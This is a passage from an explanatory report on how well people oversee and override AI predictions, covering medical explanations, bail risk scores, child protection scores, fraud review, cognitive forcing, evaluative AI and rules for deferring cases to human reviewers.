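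Kayser and colleagues also asked three radiologists to rate how much correct information each explanation contained. Explanations can be good or poor whether or not the prediction is right. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, but its explanations, which the radiologists rated highly, persuaded participants to agree. In another, it wrongly suggested a partly collapsed lung, and the poor explanations helped participants notice the mistake.

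If good explanations come with right predictions and poor ones with wrong predictions, the quality of an explanation helps a reader judge whether the prediction is right. Text and a heat map together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation in cases that fitted this pattern, but heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points in cases that went against it.

The researchers chose cases with explanations of every quality, and they note that explanations of wrong predictions generally contain much less correct information. In ordinary use, the quality of an explanation might therefore be a more reliable sign of whether the prediction is right than it was in the experiment. A model that writes more fluently could make this sign less reliable again by producing good explanations for wrong predictions.

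### A biased model and its explanations

Many people hope that explanations will show when a model relies on the wrong things, as LIME did with the model that detected snow. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that 226 of the participants saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone.

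Researchers showed clinicians predictions from an ordinary model and from models they had deliberately biased. According to a summary by Patient Safety Learning (2023), the ordinary model with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4% compared with working without AI. The biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3%, and explanations did not make up for that drop.

The problem was visible in the explanations. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The students who noticed the snow had studied machine learning and were judging the model, while the clinicians were diagnosing a patient. A highlighted patch of bone is also harder to interpret than snow, because the reader has to realize that the model might be responding to bone density and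 that bone density reveals the patient's age.

### Explaining the prediction or testing the model

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam had already argued in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021) that post-hoc explanations could not justify decisions about individual patients. Ghassemi later worked on the dermatology study.

A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model's prediction but not why, so the doctor has to guess, and will tend to assume that the model used whatever the doctor would have used. The doctor also cannot tell whether the explanation accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction for this particular patient. The three researchers therefore wanted hospitals to rely on thorough validation, which means testing a model on patients whose data were not used to train it, including patients from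 other hospitals. They thought that explanations could still help developers examine a model as a whole, but warned against making them a condition for clinical use.

The experiment with biased models supports this argument. Explanations did not better protect clinicians from the models' bias, but comparing a model's results for older and younger patients could have revealed an age bias before anyone used the model.

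Validation is also limited, because it produces averages. A doctor who knows that a model is right 90% of the time still does not know whether it is right about this patient. Testing can give more specific estimates, with separate figures for different ages, skin tones or scanners, but these are still averages over many patients.

Hatherley and colleagues argue that even approximate explanations can give clinicians a working understanding of the model, improve the combined accuracy of clinicians and AI, and help clinicians justify their decisions. The evidence on accuracy is mixed. The strongest support comes from the study in which radiologists read GPT-4's reasoning, but the results for physicians in the dermatology study are evidence against an improvement.

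The point about justification is stronger, but it applies only to explanations that people can check. A doctor can tell a patient that a mole has an irregular border, and the patient can see that it does. The border is a reason to believe the diagnosis, whatever the classifier computed. This justification comes from the doctor's own examination of the mole, so it is compatible with the critics' position. It also fits the view that explanations are useful when they help people verify a prediction.

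By 2026, Ghassemi was also concerned about how explanations affect the people who read them. She told Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (2026), that both AI and explanation methods can trigger automation bias, and that system designers must account for it.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from the difficulty of the task. A wrong prediction can greatly reduce the accuracy of people who are usually right without help, as it did for the lay participants, while people who are usually wrong, such as the primary care physicians, can only improve. A fair comparison would give the two groups tasks on which they were equally accurate without help, which the dermatology study did not do.

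Prior knowledge also matters, but wrong advice still misled the participants in the chest X-ray study and the clinicians who saw biased predictions, all of whom had medical training. Knowledge seems to help most when the explanation refers to things the reader is used to judging.

One system for diagnosing melanoma gives explanations in dermatologists' own terms. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) found that these explanations increased dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system. According to Xu and colleagues, the same study found no significant difference in diagnostic performance. A later experiment with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), found that balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations, though 20 of the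 dermatologists did worse with explanations and 34 did better.

The format then affects how much of that knowledge the reader uses. Text gives a conclusion and its reasons together, so a reader can accept both without looking closely at the image. A heat map explains less and directs the reader back to the image, which may be why adding one to the text reduced overreliance on the model when people read chest X-rays. A list of diagnoses encourages the reader to choose from it.

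When explanations improved doctors' decisions, it was mainly because doctors accepted more correct advice. Radiologists accepted as many wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning as with a short answer, and the heat maps in Senoner and colleagues' experiment did not help radiologists override wrong predictions either. A hospital that adds explanations to a diagnostic system can reasonably hope that its doctors will override fewer correct diagnoses, but it has much less reason to expect them to catch more of the system's mistakes.

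## What happens when officials, judges and analysts can override a score?

Courts, child protection agencies and online retailers have let people override scores for years, so researchers can study decisions about real defendants, children and customers. The judges and child protection workers in these studies saw a score or a recommendation but no post-hoc explanation, while the fraud analysts and the hiring and lending staff also saw explanations.

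### Judges deciding on bail

In an American bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant can go free until trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large city where judges see a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. The score predicts misconduct, which means missing a court date or getting arrested again.

A judge who releases few people will see little misconduct whatever their skill, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, the algorithm released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. The judge had detained some of those 80, so nobody could observe how they would have behaved if released. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, which let the researchers estimate this from similar defendants whom other judges had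 released.

Judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. Ninety percent did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% beat it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, notes that the sample contained only 62 judges, so only about six people beat the algorithm.

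The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but the two groups otherwise had similar backgrounds. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' release decisions from the recorded facts alone. The better judges outperformed the second algorithm's predictions of their decisions, so the extra information they used probably helped. The weaker judges did worse than the predictions of their decisions, which suggests that their use of extra information added errors.

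In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid events. After a different defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in accuracy.

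A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to contradict the finding that algorithms beat most judges. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 hearings that had been randomly assigned to include or omit the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA calculates three risk scores from a defendant's age and criminal history, and a fixed formula turns these scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or release without a deposit.

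| Judge's decision | PSA hidden from the judge | PSA shown to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| More lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge agreed with the recommendations somewhat more often after seeing them, but made wrong decisions at the same rate. A decision counted as wrong if the judge required cash from someone who would have behaved well without it, or did not require it from someone who then misbehaved. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

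Following the PSA every time would have produced more wrong decisions than the judge made, at least for missed court dates and violent crime. This is partly because the PSA was stricter, recommending cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. A stricter rule means cash bail for more people who would have behaved well, even if it ranks defendants by risk better than the judge does. Angelova and colleagues removed this effect by holding the release rate fixed. The Wisconsin trial also followed only one judge, who may belong to the skilled minority. Researchers have since run another randomised trial of the PSA in Utah, and *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from that trial to look for ways to improve the PSA.

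A recommendation can change decisions even when it adds no information about risk. In Kentucky, only some bail cases came with a recommendation. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that the underlying predictions had not changed. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge may find it easier to defend a release that goes badly if the algorithm had recommended it.

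### Child protection workers and mistaken scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20, calculated from its records. The county labelled the most serious cases "mandatory", but workers could still decline to investigate them if a supervisor approved.

A software fault then miscalculated some of the inputs. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. The investigations supported these choices, as the county offered services in more than half of the investigated cases whose scores had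 been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

Workers were not as good at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory, and 57% of those labelled that way only because of the fault.

The workers could correct scores because they had heard the call and could open the county's records, where the facts that the software had miscalculated were still correct. They had also learned to judge reports before the score existed. After the score was introduced, they investigated 71% of the reports that deserved a mandatory label, up from 58%, so they were not simply ignoring it.

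De-Arteaga and colleagues consider what would have happened if the screen had also explained the score. Workers might have spotted the fault, or they might have trusted the explanation and stopped checking the records. The study cannot settle which is more likely, but it shows that people can correct a model's errors without an explanation.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides stronger evidence from a randomised trial that measured what happened to children. In a US county, teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 that rated the risk that the county would place the child in foster care within two years. They looked at the score in at least 73% of these decisions and could disregard it.

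Children in this group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the comparison group, although the teams did not investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores. The teams' notes suggest that the score shifted their discussions towards facts it did not cover, such as recent changes in a family. Grimon and Mills think it may have saved the teams the work of searching for a family's history.

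The researchers also estimate that the teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone. This finding is less certain because the law did not allow a comparison group in which the score made the decisions. Even so, the trial is among the best evidence that people and a model can achieve complementary performance outside a laboratory.

### Fraud analysts with LIME and SHAP

Two experiments tested explanations with three professional analysts who review orders for an online retailer. A random forest scores every order for fraud risk. The retailer's software approves low-risk orders and rejects high-risk ones, and analysts decide most of those in between.

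In the first experiment in *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) showed the analysts the order alone, then added the forest's score, and finally added a list of the six facts that had affected the score most. Seeing the score reduced the analysts' accuracy from 62% to 51%, about what random guessing would achieve, since half the orders were fraudulent. Accuracy rose again with explanations, but those gains could have been due to chance.

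In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions. Only 15% of the orders were fraudulent, as in the retailer's normal work, and analysts could pass doubtful orders to a senior colleague. One group of orders came with explanations that listed random facts.

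The researchers also measured the cost of mistakes. They assumed that blocking a good order loses the sale half the time, and that one time in ten it also loses future orders worth three times as much. The expected loss is therefore 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the order's value. Approving a fraudulent order costs three times its value. They expressed the total loss as a share of what perfect decisions would earn:

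loss = (0.8 × good orders blocked + 3 × fraudulent orders approved) / (4 × all good orders)

Each term is the total value of those orders. The 4 counts the sale itself plus the future orders.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy, first experiment | Accuracy, second experiment | Loss | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Order and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
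| With LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| With random facts | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |

The last two columns are from the second experiment, and the times include a ten-minute penalty for each order that an analyst passed on.

As with the circuit boards, accuracy is a poor measure here, because approving every order would be right about 85% of the time. But if good and fraudulent orders had the same average value, approving every order would lose about 13% (3 × 0.15 / (4 × 0.85)), so the analysts' reviews did save money.

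The score made analysts faster without significantly changing the loss. Adding explanations slowed them down again and did not significantly improve accuracy or loss. Real explanations did no better than random ones. Yet analysts said they were sure of their decision 36% of the time with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone.

The study had only three analysts, so its results may not hold for others. The analysts also saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice could account for some of the differences in speed. But the results fit Fok and Weld's argument about verification, because an analyst who sees the delivery address listed as suspicious still has to find out whether it is. In interviews, the analysts asked for context that would help them check, such as whether the highlighted facts were accurate and how the company had decided similar cases before.

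### Hiring and lending advice that discriminates

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist discriminatory advice (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). It recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant made 12 choices between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed addition or decided how much borrowed money to return.

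One group decided alone, a second had advice from a "fair" random forest that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a forest that used both and favoured men and Germans. The advice came with a LIME-based explanation that graded each of an applicant's characteristics. With the discriminatory forest, a man might have two plus signs beside his gender and a woman two minus signs. The researchers had also told participants that relying on this forest might lead them to discriminate.

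Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. Those advised by the fair model showed no such preference, and those advised by the discriminatory model discriminated against women, even though the explanation openly showed the unfair reason.

The experiment gave participants some reason to go along with the discrimination, because their pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had performed, and most would have earned more by always following either forest. Some may have noticed the discrimination and accepted it. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. As with the biased diagnostic models, testing the model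 before use would be a safer protection.

### Reviews that take about a second

Some organisations have a reviewer in name only. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a system used by Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. PXDX checks claims against a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for each illness, and flags those that do not match. It uses fixed rules instead of a trained model, but a doctor still has to sign each refusal.

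Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months. Former employees said the doctors signed refusals in batches without opening patients' files. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system was meant to speed up payment. It denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them but did not answer detailed questions about the figures. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), a lawsuit followed over whether this process counted as the individual review that California law requires.

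A low override rate is weaker evidence of nominal review than a review time of 1.2 seconds per case. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk of repeated domestic violence, and officers can raise its score. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study that found officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* concludes from this rate that officers leave the decision to the algorithm. That may be true, but officers would also keep a good score if they agreed with it. The figure is also old, and The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the government has since announced major changes.

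### Information, time, feedback and authority

None of these studies changed one working condition at a time, so the reasons overrides succeed can only be inferred by comparing very different workplaces. The explanation with the clearest support is that people had information the model lacked. Child protection workers knew what a caller had just said, which the score did not include. Fraud analysts mostly looked at the same order data as the model, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that both picked up the same signals. In the hiring experiment, participants saw only facts that the discriminatory model had already used. But outside information is not enough by itself, since every bail judge had some and most used it badly.

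Reviewers also need time to use what they know. The social workers discussed each family as a team, and Grimon and Mills found the largest gains in complex cases. Cigna's doctors could not have learned anything about a patient in 1.2 seconds. The fraud analysts decided more slowly when they had explanations, which suggests that extra time helps only if reviewers use it to examine the case.

The role of feedback is harder to establish. The better bail judges had no more years of experience than the weaker ones, which suggests that practice alone teaches little. Judges never learn how the people they detained would have behaved. The hiring and lending staff complained that they did not find out whether their own decisions or the AI's had been right. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so the doctors who signed the refusals would never have heard about most of the wrong ones.

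A reviewer can correct a recommendation only if they have the authority to refuse it. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, cites a survey of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, which found that the oversight often gives people no meaningful control. Pressure can also weaken formal authority. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, but defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

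The power to override a score also lets unskilled reviewers do harm, as most of the bail judges did. Angelova and colleagues therefore argue against a single rule for overrides, because the right amount of freedom depends on the reviewer's skill. To measure that skill, a court has to check how each judge's overrides turned out.

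## How can review be arranged so that people catch more errors?

Besides providing explanations, an institution can change when the reviewer sees the prediction, what appears beside it, what the reviewer learns afterwards and which cases reach the reviewer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sorts most remedies for overreliance into those that encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand the AI and its reliability.

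### Judging before seeing the prediction

A reviewer who sees the model's answer first may only look for reasons to agree with it. Cognitive forcing means interrupting this habit at the moment of decision. The idea comes from medicine, where a checklist or a planned pause can make a doctor consider another diagnosis. One form of it for AI is two-step review, in which the reviewer records an answer before seeing the model's and can then revise it. If the model's answer differs from the one the reviewer recorded, the reviewer has a reason to look again.

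Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing with 199 online participants, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but on a quarter of the meals it missed the right ingredient. Participants saw the suggestion at once in the ordinary versions, while each forcing version made them answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it.

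| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing significantly reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse on these meals than people without AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. Judging by the averages, when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it, which cancelled most of the gain from reduced overreliance.

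The 2021 results combine the three versions of forcing, which did not differ significantly, so they do not show that judging first works by itself. Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work, which was true of finding the best replacement. But people who enjoy such work and people who don't both became much better at spotting the ingredient the AI had missed.

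### Later tests of two-step review

Later experiments have been less encouraging. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Everyone answered once before seeing the AI's suggestion. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the second step, when the suggestion was shown. To test attention, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation. Of the people who passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed the instruction.

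In that hidden test, the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, so people had little reason to read on. Across the study, people spent about 46% less time on the second step when the AI agreed with them. Two-step review may therefore lead people to examine disagreements more closely than mistakes they share with the model.

The same team then compared the two arrangements directly in *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026). They gave 298 people 15 student records each, with AI suggestions that were right for 11 of them. People who answered before seeing the suggestion accepted significantly more of the wrong suggestions than people who saw it at once, with or without an explanation. The researchers suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's answer.

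Differences between the tasks may partly explain the conflict with the 2021 result. An attentive person could see the overlooked ingredient in the photograph, but a student's record can't show for certain whether the student will drop out. Judging first improves people's chances of catching an error only if they can spot it by examining the case themselves. The later experiment was also limited because each person saw only four wrong suggestions and earned nothing extra for accuracy.

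In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of letting people request help from software. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, and the software's advice was right for 92.5% of pairs. In the first experiment, participants could request the advice, and did so for 27% of pairs. They followed requested advice more often than advice that appeared automatically. In the second, the advice always appeared, and participants could request a score for how similar the faces were. They requested it for 13% of pairs, apparently when they doubted the advice, and then followed the advice less often. Neither arrangement made participants more accurate overall.

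In the third experiment, 86 people first judged each pair on their own and saw the advice only if it contradicted their judgment. The table shows errors as a share of all decisions.

| Kind of error | Advice shown with the photographs | Advice shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Made the software's mistake unprompted, so saw no advice | – | 1.9% |
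| All errors | 7.7% | 6.8% |

People made fewer errors of the first two kinds when the advice appeared only after a disagreement. But when the software was wrong, they made the same mistake about a quarter of the time, so no disagreement prompted them to look again. The overall difference between the arrangements could have been due to chance. With advice after a disagreement, people were right 93.2% of the time, slightly more often than the software alone.

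The break-even ratio for software this accurate is 12.3. If an override is any final answer that differs from the software's, participants' ratio was 11.9 when advice came with the photographs and 14.4 when it came after a disagreement.

### Doctors and a failing heart-sound AI

All of these experiments used a model whose accuracy stayed the same. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) reports a trial that tested whether medical reviewers would notice a model getting worse. The paper describes its 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were doctors in specialist training, and 11 were experienced doctors.

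Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They could replay each recording and see two visual displays of the sound. The researchers told participants that the AI had been right 96% of the time in testing, then edited its recommendations so that it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the visual displays also came from different recordings, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

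Half the participants saw the AI's answer before hearing the recording. The others classified the recording first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

Accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first set to 58% in the last. Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not help. In the last set, people who did so were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for people who saw the AI's answer first. The AI was always wrong in that set and only two answers were possible, so these percentages also show how often each group overrode the AI.

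Participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer did not become significantly less accurate in their first answers as the AI got worse, but they replaced some right answers with the AI's wrong ones. Their confidence in their first answers still fell, and it did so sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI. After the trial, only 12.5% of participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when asked about changes.

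The trial is stronger evidence that judging first failed to help than that it did harm. In the last set, the groups differed by little more than one recording per person, and individual scores varied widely. By a standard calculation, that difference alone could be due to chance, although the groups' overall patterns across the four sets differed significantly. The decline was also faster and more complete than in most real faults, and participants had no patient to examine.

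Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. While the AI worked well, participants fell short of the first standard, as they were right 81% of the time and the AI was right 90% of the time. Once the AI began to fail, they did worse than a person alone.

Other evidence supports this. In the dermatology study described earlier, the order made little difference to final accuracy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Recording a first answer is still useful because it shows which way the prediction moved the reviewer, but an institution should not count it as protection against errors until it has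 tested the practice on its own cases.

### Evidence for and against each answer

Two-step review still ends with a recommendation that the reviewer must accept or reject. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes "evaluative AI", in which the software gives no recommendation and instead shows evidence for and against each answer the reviewer is considering.

Miller bases this approach on research showing that experts use intuition to narrow the options to a few, then look for evidence for and against each. A recommendation can interrupt this process by fixing attention on one option, and an ordinary explanation then adds reasons for that option. He intends the approach for important, fairly infrequent decisions, where people have time to explore.

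Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that measures the weight of evidence each fact x provides for an answer h:

weight(h, x) = log[ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

The fraction compares how common the fact is when the answer is right with how common it is when the answer is wrong. The weight is positive if the fact supports the answer and negative if it counts against it.

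Suppose that 80% of borrowers who repaid had a permanent job, compared with 40% of those who defaulted. A permanent job then has a weight of log 2, or about +0.69, for "will repay". If 20% of those who repaid had high debt, compared with 60% of those who defaulted, high debt has a weight of log ⅓, or about −1.10. If the two facts are independent within each group, the weights for an applicant with both add up to −0.41.

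The combined evidence counts against repayment, but the applicant will probably still repay if four in five borrowers do. The starting odds are then 4 to 1, and the evidence changes them to 4 × 2 × ⅓, or about 2.7 to 1, which is a 73% chance of repayment. An officer who saw only the evidence could easily reach the wrong conclusion, so the display would also need to show how often borrowers repay.

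In an experiment by Le and colleagues, 302 people judged whether house prices were low, medium or high. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three answers, but not the prediction.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence on every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the model's answer when it was wrong | 73.9% | 53.3% |
| Gave a different answer when it was right | 17.8% | 24.4% |

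People who saw evidence on every answer also gave better estimates of how likely each price range was, and they took about the same time. But the model was wrong about half the houses, which favours any display that makes people follow it less. With a model that is right a share a of the time, and assuming that every avoided overreliance leads to a right answer, the new display improves accuracy only if

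(1 − a) × 20.6 > a × 6.6, which means a < 0.76

The loan forest is right 83% of the time, so the same changes in behaviour would make decisions about it worse.

The approach also fails when the evidence is misleading. For one house whose price was high, the evidence favoured a medium price, and everyone who saw the evidence chose medium.

A second test, Kornowicz's *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), found no significant improvement. Participants used 20 facts about each of four people to estimate how likely that person was to earn more than the median income. They could click to see SHAP scores sorted into evidence for and against, but engaged with them only superficially. Le and colleagues had shown the evidence by default, so people may benefit from it only when they don't have to ask for it, although the tasks and pay also differed. Developers have since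 applied Miller's idea to skin cancer images in *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024), but neither of the two tests involved medical professionals.

### Confidence, practice and feedback

A reviewer could check more selectively by knowing which predictions are likely to be wrong. A model's confidence score helps with this only if it is calibrated, meaning that

P(prediction is right | stated confidence is p) = p

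If a model is calibrated, then 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, for example, are right. Developers can compare the model's confidence scores with how often it is right on cases it did not see in training, and adjust the scores if they do not match.

Showing people the AI's confidence has not been enough to improve their decisions. In the meal experiment, results when the AI's confidence was shown whenever it was unsure did not differ significantly from those with an explanation alone. In the meta-analysis of 74 studies described earlier, showing confidence also did not produce complementary performance.

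Using the model's confidence to decide what to display may work better. Kornowicz cites an experiment in which people overrelied less when the software showed recommendations only where the AI was more likely to be correct. In another, people classified images more accurately when the software showed the most likely answers instead of a single one.

A general accuracy figure can mislead people when conditions change, as the advertised 96% may have done in the heart-sound trial. Kokje and colleagues cite their earlier study, in which people followed face-matching software more often when told it was more accurate, even though its real accuracy stayed the same. An institution that displays an accuracy figure therefore needs to keep it current and base it on its own cases.

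Reviewers would learn how a particular model fails by practicing on its known errors. A bank could give loan officers past applications that the forest misjudged, mixed with others it judged correctly, and tell them the result after each decision. Officers might learn that the forest underrates people on parental leave. Such practice is more specific than general training about bias, which seems to do little. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which interventions at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about errors in reasoning.

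Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, suggests in *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026) that organisations test reviewers by mixing known errors into their work and measuring how many they catch. The test must also count the correct predictions that reviewers reject, since someone who overrides everything would catch every error. It needs a fair number of planted errors, because a reviewer who catches 30 of 50 could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from about 46% to 74%. Because the planted errors are already known, a good score doesn't show that reviewers would notice a new kind of error.

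Feedback on ordinary cases teaches people mostly about the model's successes, because most predictions are right. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier face-matching study in which people learned after each decision whether they had been correct. They relied on the advice more after repeatedly seeing that it was right. That is reasonable if the model stays accurate, but such feedback gives reviewers little practice in recognising errors. The reanalysis of studies with feedback found only suggestive evidence that feedback makes explanations more useful.

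### Choosing which cases to review

All of these remedies require the reviewer to be more discerning. Deferral instead changes which cases the reviewer receives, by sending a case to a person when the model is likely to do worse on it.

The simplest method is rejection by confidence. If p(x) is the model's confidence in its prediction for case x, and t is a threshold that the institution chooses, the rule is

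send x to a person if p(x) < t

This rule doesn't account for how well the person would do. Some cases are hard for everyone, and a person may do no better than the model on them.

Learning to defer takes the person's ability into account. Developers train a second rule, r, on past cases for which they know the right answer, the model's answer and a person's answer. The rule equals 1 if the case goes to a person and 0 if the model decides. Training looks for the rule that minimises the average of

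loss = (1 − r) × [model wrong] + r × ( [person wrong] + c )

Each square bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise, and c is the cost of a person's time, measured on the same scale as an error. (Because the loss jumps when r changes from 0 to 1, developers usually train with a smoother version of it.) The best possible rule is to

send x to a person if P(person wrong | x) + c < P(model wrong | x)

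Two invented loan applications show how the methods can disagree. The confidence threshold is 80%, and c is 0.02.

| Applicant | Chance that the model is wrong | Chance that the officer is wrong | Rejection by confidence | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New business with no accounts | 40% | 45% | Officer decides | Model decides |
| On parental leave | 15% | 5% | Model decides | Officer decides |

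The officer is no better than the model at judging new businesses, so sending the new-business case to the officer wastes time. The parental-leave case is worth sending, even though the model is fairly confident, because the officer knows more about parental leave than the model does.

In medical uses, different errors need different weights. Suppose software examines an ultrasound image of a lump in the thyroid gland and gives a 95% chance that it is harmless. If missing a cancer counts as a loss of 10 and an unnecessary biopsy as a loss of 1, accepting the software's answer has an expected loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. If a specialist would miss a cancer in 2% of such cases and wrongly order a biopsy in 10%, the specialist's expected loss is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Even though the software is 95% confident, the case should go to the specialist as long as the review itself adds a loss of less than 0.2.

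With real thyroid scans, the software's accuracy can also depend on the operator, because it analyzes only the images the operator takes. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with a system called S-Detect. The system was correct for between two and five of the patients, depending on the operator. About 70% of the operators' own biopsy recommendations were correct, both before and after they saw the system's answer. A deferral rule trained on one hospital's scans could therefore send the wrong cases to specialists at another.

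The thyroid review recommends checking image quality, having the software decline to answer when an image is unsuitable, and giving clinicians a way to reach an expert. It also advises hospitals to record the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. Those records, combined with the eventual diagnosis, would supply the data needed for learning to defer. A bank's data would be less complete, because it would have no outcomes for the applicants it had refused.

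### A thousand cases

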